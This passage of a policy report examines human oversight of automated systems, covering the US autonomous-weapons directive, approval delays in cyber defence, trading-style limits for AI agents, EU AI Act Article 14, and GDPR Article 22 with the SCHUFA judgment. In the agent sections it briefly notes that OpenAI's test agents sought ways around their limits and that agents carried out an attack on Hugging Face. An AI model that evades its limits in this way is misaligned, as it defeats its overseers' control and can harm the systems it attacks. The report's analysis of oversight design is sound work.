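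The US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon is autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. That includes weapons with a person on the loop, meaning an operator who can override them.

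The directive sets no fixed amount of human judgement. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the requirement means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. For the ship's defences, the important human decision is whether to switch them on, given what else is flying nearby.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Defences against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this senior review only if they meet all of these conditions:

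- An operator supervises the weapon and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- The weapon selects and engages only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones rather than individual people.
- It is used for local defence, to intercept an attack that is time-critical or that comes in numbers meant to overwhelm the defenders.
- It protects either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries it.

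A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets. Neither exemption allows a weapon to roam in search of targets. Exempt weapons must still undergo legal review and meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement. The exemption is narrow because it depends on where the weapon is and what it shoots at, and an inspector can check both before anyone fires it.

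The Pentagon can also approve other autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, called the January 2023 revision of the directive "not a major policy change" and said the directive doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

Many campaigners and some governments want a stricter test, "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. Supporters of this test object that the word "appropriate" lets a military decide how little human involvement is enough. The law of war requires judgements about particular circumstances, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians for the military advantage it brings. Supporters argue that a person has to make that judgement for each attack, and that otherwise nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result.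 A shared minimum standard would also bind states whose internal reviews are weaker than the American one.

Opponents reply that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". If meaningful control means that a person approves each shot, it would rule out missile defences that protect crews today. If it means that people set the place, duration and type of target in advance, it comes close to what the directive already requires. American officials have also argued that a weapon that selects targets automatically can be more accurate than one aimed by hand.

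In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain decided to fire, so the strict form of human control was present. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them when the ship's own system recorded it climbing. The case shows that a human decision is no protection when people misread the evidence under pressure. But it doesn't support leaving the decision to a machine either, because a weapon set to fire at anything that approached might have shot down the airliner too. People can't approve each shot against eight missiles in 50 seconds. The argument for meaningful human control is stronger for weapons outside the exemption, where there is time to decide and more civilians may be nearby.

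The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. News coverage has not reported a new version, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American forces and their allies at risk. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order put the little-known directive at the centre of a dispute in Washington about the military use of AI.

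Some analysts want the definitions to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a separate weapon system. That would matter for human judgement, because an officer who approves a strike from a list compiled by that software makes only the last of several choices. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap in the definitions but favours updating them over replacing them.

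### Is human approval too slow for cyber defence?

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities. Companies that defend their own networks have no equivalent of the missile-defence exemption and decide for themselves which defensive actions need approval. In March 2026, Google Cloud's chief operating officer and other speakers at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry, argued that human approval is too slow against attacks run by AI agents. Google Cloud sells security software that automates detection and response, so it benefits if customers accept this argument.

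A company can test the claim by adding up the time its defenders need. Suppose its software takes five minutes to detect an intruder, an analyst needs two minutes to decide whether to disconnect the affected computer, and disconnecting it takes another five. The alert also has to wait until the analyst is free. With the queue delays worked out earlier for approval requests, the totals are:

| | Analyst busy 50% of the time | 90% | 97% |
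|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Queue | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Decision | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Action | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 14 minutes | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |

The security company CrowdStrike, which sells automated defences, reported that in 2024 criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. These figures describe intruders in general, not AI agents. If they are accurate, the analyst who is busy half the time would stop the average intruder well before it reached a second computer, but the analyst who is busy 97% of the time would be too late. Neither analyst would stop the fastest intruder in time, and nor would a system with no human decision, because detection and action alone take ten minutes.

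The claim is therefore right about the fastest attacks but overstated for the average one. In the table, the analyst takes two minutes to decide, and most of the delay in the slower cases comes from the queue. A company can shorten the queue by hiring another analyst or by sending her fewer false alarms, and an analyst would still approve each disconnection.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented attack by agents, and it was slower than the vendors suggest such attacks are. Even the 70-minute response would have interrupted the agents' 13-hour advance. Faster approval would barely have shortened the days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents, because nobody there had a proposed response to approve. But one attack doesn't show how fast the next will be, and more capable agents may take minutes where these took hours.

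Automatic response can also shut down legitimate systems when there is no attack. In April 2010 a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake a core Windows file for a virus. The software removed or quarantined the file, and many office computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

Even an accurate detector makes this mistake often when attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 logins a day, 10 of them by intruders, and its software classifies 99% of both kinds correctly. It will catch nearly all the intruders but also flag about 100 employees. If it locks every flagged account automatically, about ten out of eleven locks will be mistakes. An attacker who learns what triggers the response can also set it off deliberately to disrupt the company.

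How much this matters depends on what the software shuts down. An employee who loses access to her laptop for ten minutes can call the help desk, but a hospital that loses access to its patient records during an operation may not be able to wait. A company can let software disconnect a single laptop or suspend a login at once, then have an analyst confirm or reverse the action within minutes. It can require human approval for shutting down a whole service, and name in advance who makes that decision and who replaces her at night. Similarly, under the European trading rules, software stops the trading system and an employee decides whether to restart it.

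### What AI agents can take over from trading

The rule about restarting also works well for AI agents. A company can have software suspend an agent after a set number of failed logins, deletions or payments, and require a named person to review what happened before it resumes. That person gets one request per suspension instead of one per action, and the agent does nothing during the review. Whoever approves the restart needs to know what caused the problem. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 5 July was a restart of this kind, and it failed because the people who approved it did not know the cause.

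The rules on who controls the limits can also be applied to agents. Under the European regulation, a broker that gives clients electronic access to a market must pass every client order through its own pre-trade controls, and only the broker may change the settings. The equivalent for agents is that neither the agent nor the employee who wants the task finished can raise a limit. This rule is needed more for agents than for trading software, because OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their limits, which Knight's router did not do even when it ran out of control.

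Trading firms also treat an update as a new decision. ESMA says a firm should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, adjusting alert thresholds or altering the logic of a kill function. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. A company that followed this practice with coding agents would have someone review each new model or default setting before employees used it. Such a review should catch the switch of Claude Code's starting mode from Manual to auto.

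Numeric limits only partly carry over to AI agents. Every share order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can add up its orders and compare the total with its capital. Some of what an agent does can be counted the same way, such as money spent, files deleted, messages sent or outside websites contacted. Limits on these would stop a runaway agent much as a working $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's router. They would also catch a dangerous total that a human approver would probably miss, since most of Knight's 4 million trades would have looked unremarkable to anyone approving them one at a time.

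Many harmful agent actions have no such total. Deleting a database counts as one deletion, and sending a customer's medical file to the wrong address counts as one e-mail, both well below any sensible limit. Whether either action is acceptable depends on what the database or file contains and what the user wanted, which a threshold can't measure. For these actions, a company still has to rely on restricted permissions, machine review or human approval.

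## The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly lets the companies that build and use AI systems choose when a person has to decide, whereas the European trading rules specify those moments. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems while those systems are in use. The article doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", although lawyers and journalists often use it to describe the Act. One example is McClune (2026), *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, which argues that this person needs a real job to do.

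The Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Neither group has to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus did not change what Article 14 requires.

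### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first of the five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during use, with suitable interface tools. "Effectively" sets a standard for the result, but the Act gives no catch rate or other number for measuring it.

The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't replace accuracy testing, which Article 15 requires separately, with a human reviewer.

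Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
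- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Only paragraph 5 bars action until people have confirmed a result. It concerns remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. If a camera at a stadium matches a visitor to a banned person, staff may not turn him away until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained. Article 26 forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

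### Why the Act does not require approval of every output

A person on the loop can satisfy Article 14. The text doesn't support the common claim that a person must approve each output of a high-risk system. Under paragraph 4, an overseer can override an output, though she may never need to, and can halt a system that is already running. Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check to the ordinary measures, which would make little sense if those measures already included approval of every result.

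For some systems, though, approval may be the only adequate measure under paragraph 3. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart insulin pump. The pump proposes a dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient receives it. A wrong dose can do serious harm before anyone can reverse it, so watching the pump and stopping it later would not be enough.

AESIA's guideline goes further than the Act. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the number of actions is high, and it discourages on-the-loop oversight because harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. But it also says that people often can't intervene in every action when volumes are high, and it doesn't explain how a company with thousands of outputs a day should reconcile these positions. The guideline isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to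 reflect the Omnibus.

Adding a person to a system does not take it out of the high-risk category under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), though some companies assume it does. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement changes neither the purpose of a system nor the area in which it operates, so it does not affect the classification. Angene (2026) applies this to employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, noting that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice.

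An exemption in Article 6(3) gives human review some weight. A provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a reviewer may still over-rely on such a system. No authority checks the provider's judgment beforehand, and a system that qualifies is not subject to Article 14. As the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most tools that score individual applicants don't qualify.

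### What providers and deployers owe

A software company that sells a hiring tool to a retailer is the provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market. It must build the means of oversight, such as a screen that shows why the tool rejected an applicant and a button that reverses the rejection.

The retailer is the deployer, the body that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It is otherwise free to organise its own staff. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the law as amended, shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of this duty.

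The retailer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system at the workplace. It must also tell applicants that the tool is involved in decisions about them.

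Together the two articles address all five conditions for a working safeguard, but each only in part.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Overseers can intervene or stop the system | Whether they act before an output takes effect, except under paragraph 5 |
| Capacity | "Necessary support" for overseers | How many cases one person may handle |
| Information | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | Whether they see evidence from another source |
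| Judgement | Awareness of automation bias, competence and training | How many errors they must catch |
| Authority | Power to override, and authority from the deployer | Whether work targets may discourage refusals |

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers' teams often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can identify the person responsible, but it can't show that she has time to read the cases or that anyone acts on her objections.

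National authorities can punish a breach of either set of duties with a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They found no explanation in the Act's history for why it names only this one. The article's wording is weak, since the provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias but has no express duty to reduce it.

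A provider might try to comply by displaying an on-screen warning that people tend to trust the system too much. A reviewer can read the warning, agree with it and still approve a wrong rejection. In the survey of software developers discussed earlier, those who had heard of incidents with coding agents did not report more careful approval. Laux and Ruschemeier consider a warning alone insufficient. They argue that because paragraph 1 demands effective oversight, the measures must reduce the likelihood of the bias, and someone must check that they do. No court has yet ruled on that interpretation.

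The Act also places this duty only on the provider, although the deployer can affect the bias too. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing, training and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions, all of which psychologists have linked to automation bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that a deployer must help prevent the bias as far as it controls the causes.

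Because the Act names only automation bias, it may also lead providers to encourage too little trust in their systems. People sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A provider worried about fines could have its system label its results as doubtful so that reviewers reject more of them. Rejecting correct results would harm the deployer and the people affected.

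Enforcement is harder still, because one wrong approval can't prove automation bias. The reviewer may have misread the file or disagreed with the applicant's supporters. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in experiments, and re-running a company's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers or look for signs of inattention in the times recorded for each decision.

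An expert also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that sets a fairness limit for its hiring tool, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the limit. But the deployer may reasonably consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on the context of each case. With groups this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

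These difficulties arise in proving that a bias caused a particular decision, and an authority may not need to prove that. If reviewers miss most of the errors that a tester plants among their cases, their oversight is not effective, whether the cause is automation bias, fatigue or a bad interface.

### Experiments on people who oversee algorithms

Article 14 relies on suitably equipped people being able to catch a system's errors. Ben Green questioned whether they can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and compared them with research on how people perform. He concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies can make matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person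 who supervises it. Green recommended that agencies show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested the assumption in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Gaudeul and co-authors recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, though the participants' own biases still had an effect.

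In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues described this conflict of duties in their example of a personnel manager. An employer would have to tell reviewers when to override a recommendation and accept the consequences for the business when they do, because more training in how the system works would not resolve the conflict.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and co-authors, 2025) reports a similar result from an American experiment in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

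The same experiment offers limited support for raising awareness. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious associations. Taking it could make them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. But the test addressed stereotypes about race and status, not reliance on machines, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

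People do not always defer to algorithms more than to other advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, to compare how closely people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias in any of the three. The participants in the last experiment were civil servants, who may have been more cautious because it took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits. The comparison doesn't rule out that people follow both kinds of advice too readily.

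*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that oversight helped in a study of real decisions. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault produced wrong scores for some cases. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the county's records. They were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

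The hotline study and the hiring experiments probably had different results because they involved different kinds of error. A risk score that is far too low can look wrong beside a caller's description of an injured child. Discrimination is much harder to recognise in one file, because rejecting a particular woman may seem plausible and the pattern appears only across many applicants. The hotline study was observational and measured how often staff followed the score, so it can't show what share of errors they caught. It does support giving overseers evidence from a source other than the system, which Article 14 doesn't require.

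### Standards and tests

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into instructions engineers can follow. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider applies one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard for human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in English as Part 3 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. By contrast, the quality management standard has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

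The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring, with no separate category for approval of every output. Like Article 14, it treats remote biometric identification separately, and that part covers technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed results. Other clauses deal with reaction time, overloaded overseers, cases where a person can't intervene in real time, and tests for automation bias. If the final version makes such tests compulsory for those who follow it, it will fill part of the gap that Laux and Ruschemeier found. They would also like it to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures change as the evidence does.

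The standard may be published before all the criticism of it has been addressed. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided as a temporary measure that AI standards could skip the usual final vote after a positive enquiry. In that case, they would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking a company's compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap, but a company can pass even if its overseers miss most errors. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and the tester measures whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.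 It requires specialists and may have to be repeated after each update, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. But a checklist seems a poor way to decide which companies need the empirical test, since the Joint Research Centre's professionals would probably have passed one. The number of cases and the seriousness of possible harm would be better criteria.

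AESIA's guideline includes a practical version of the empirical test. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, and the deployer records whether the overseer notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. Overseers who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual, so the result probably overstates how often they catch errors in everyday work.

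A larger test also gives a more precise estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. Neither the Act nor the Spanish guideline specifies what rate would be good enough.

### An agent that screens 5,000 applicants a day

Suppose the retailer's hiring tool is an agent that reads 5,000 applications a day, invites 500 people to interviews and rejects 4,500. Annex III covers filtering job applications, and the agent profiles applicants, so the exemption for low-risk systems does not apply. A proper check of one application takes three minutes, and a reviewer can read for six hours a day.

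| Design | Review time per day | Reviewers | Likely position under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | 250 hours | 42 | Can comply, if reviewers catch errors |
| Five people approve every output | 30 hours | 5 | Doubtful, with 22 seconds per application |
| People decide the 500 closest cases | 25 hours | About 4 | Incomplete, because nobody checks the clear rejections |
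| Rejections wait two days while people check 5% of them | 11 hours | About 2 | Can comply, if people can reverse whole batches |
| A manager has a stop button and a monthly report | Almost none | None | Unlikely to comply |

The second design has a human in the loop and is probably the easiest to defend with an organisational chart. But the logs would record about 22 seconds for each decision, which an expert witness could use as evidence against the retailer.

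The fourth design has people on the loop, and the two-day delay lets them act before applicants receive a rejection. If a fault causes 1% of the rejections, or 45 a day, a random sample of 225 has a 90% chance of including at least one faulty rejection. A reviewer who recognises only half of such errors has a 68% chance of noticing one on the first day. She could then hold the whole batch while someone looks for the cause.

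The retailer should also compare selection rates. Suppose the agent invites 200 of 2,500 women and 300 of 2,500 men. The women's rate is 8% and the men's 12%, a ratio of 67%. A gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance, although it doesn't prove discrimination. For this risk, monitoring the totals is better oversight than approving each output. Forty-two reviewers who each read 120 applications could easily miss the gap, while a program that adds up the results would find it in seconds.

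A combination of designs has the best case for compliance. People decide the 500 closest applications, check a sample of the remaining rejections and review the selection rates every day. That takes about 36 hours of reading, or six reviewers. The provider supplies controls to reverse one decision or a whole batch, and the retailer tests its reviewers with planted errors before it starts. This conclusion is a judgement based on the text and the evidence, since no authority has yet enforced Article 14.

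The automatic rejections could be unlawful even if the system complies with Article 14, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Whether general-purpose agents fall under Article 14

Article 14 would not apply to most of the agents in the earlier cases. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so autonomy alone doesn't make an agent high-risk. Writing software and paying suppliers are not on the Annex III list. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and research and testing before a system reaches the market, which would cover experiments like OpenAI's. Its chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent of Article 14.

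Laux and Ruschemeier cite a 2021 Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The Commission made that estimate before companies sold agents that can do almost any office task. Under the draft guidelines, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a general-purpose system can be high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses across the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. If a provider's terms of use forbid recruitment but its advertisement shows the agent ranking job candidates, the provider would have trouble relying on the exclusion.

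The draft guidelines also treat several agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system. The retailer could not avoid Article 14 by having one agent summarise applications, a second score them and a third send the rejections. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may change them after its consultation.

A clear exclusion moves the duties to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If the retailer's personnel department uses an ordinary office agent to screen applicants, the retailer may have to meet Article 14's design requirements for software that it did not build and can't fully inspect. The retailer can add a review screen and delay the rejection letters, but it depends on the agent's developer for information about when the underlying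 model is likely to be wrong.

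## Data protection law: when a person's involvement counts

The retailer whose agent rejects thousands of job applicants a day has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as the AI Act. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", though it doesn't take a hiring tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

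### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The article is worded as an individual's right, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is a prohibition, so it protects even people who never invoke it. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The company must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved".

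Suppose a bank's software proposes refusing 400 loan applications a day, and one officer has to confirm each refusal before the bank sends it. If her click were enough to make the decision human, the bank could avoid all these restrictions by paying one salary. It would still need a lawful basis for using the applicants' data, but it would no longer need one of the three exceptions.

The EU's national data protection authorities anticipated this in joint guidelines issued through the Article 29 Working Party. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. She should also consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing the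 outcome, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated.

These criteria cover authority, information and part of judgement. They don't limit how many cases one person may handle, so a bank could give its officer full authority and complete files but not enough time to read them.

### How organisations describe their own systems

Only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Many others classify their systems as "decision support". In finance, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. For nearly all of these uses, the legal position therefore depends on what the person involved actually does.

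The ICO infers from such figures that solely automated decisions are rare, because many systems keep some human involvement, but its own investigation of recruitment gives reason to doubt this. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO found that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, since hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

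The ICO doesn't claim that these employers set out to evade the law, and many may have believed their own description. But a company has little reason to question a description that spares it legal duties.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after a private German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders.

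A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

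That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU said yes, and took the three conditions in turn:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
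3. The score affected the applicant significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

The CJEU also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Companies could then circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

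SCHUFA therefore couldn't rely on a bank employee's later involvement. The CJEU held that the decision was made at the moment of scoring, when no person was involved, so it did not have to examine how carefully anyone at the bank read the file. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the bank's own refusal might be solely automated, but did not rule that it was.

The judgment leaves some doubt about whether a score counts as the decision when a bank calculates it and the bank's own officer confirms the refusals. There is a good argument that it does, because a score that settles nearly every application has the same effect on the applicant whoever calculates it. The argument against is that the CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another uses it, and a bank that built its own scoring system can explain how the system works.

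Lawyers disagree about how far the CJEU's reasoning extends. Cloisters, a set of London barristers, reads it in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* as covering any case in which automated information significantly influences a decision. That is broader than the judgment, which concerned a score with a "determining role". Boardman and Lölfing take a narrower view in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They call the CJEU's premise questionable because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders to consider other factors. But a contract term is weak evidence of what lenders do, and the CJEU was relying on the Wiesbaden court's findings of fact. Boardman and Lölfing have a stronger case when they say that the judgment does not cover a score that is only one factor among several.

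Verfassungsblog points out that this distinction is hard to apply in practice, because the same score may be a decision when one bank treats it as final but only information when another weighs it against other evidence. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how each buyer will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision.

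The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. The only provision that might do so was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. If Paragraph 31 does not authorise the scoring, SCHUFA has no legal basis for it and breaches the prohibition.

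The CJEU returned to trade secrecy in February 2025, in an Austrian case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the person affected is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling makes Article 22 more demanding for the companies it covers, so they have more to gain from being able to say that a person decided.

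### Review before a decision and intervention after it

A person can also intervene after an automated decision. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the individual the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, distinguishes this "intervention" from a person's "involvement" in making the decision. Only involvement can take a decision outside the rule. A bank that refuses loans automatically and offers a telephone number for complaints is still making solely automated decisions.

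| | Involvement before the decision | Intervention afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases the person sees | All of them | Those in which someone asks |
| Legal effect | The decision is no longer solely automated | The decision stays automated, with a safeguard |
| Evidence available | The file and the machine's output | The same, plus what the individual adds |
| Main weakness | Too many cases to read properly | People who don't complain get no review |

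In the terms used for AI agents, the first person is in the loop. The second arrives after the system has acted, when the applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. But intervention gives the reviewer more time for each case and more information. If 2% of the bank's 400 refused applicants ask for a review, the officer has eight files a day and 45 minutes for each. The applicant can also give the officer information the software lacked, for example that a debt on her record belongs to somebody with the same name.

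Neither role replaces the other. LOTI, a body that helps London councils use technology, asks in its report *Humans in the lead* (2026) for human review to be timely, meaningful and competent in either role. A bank that counts its complaints desk as proof of human involvement would meet that standard only for the few applicants who complain.

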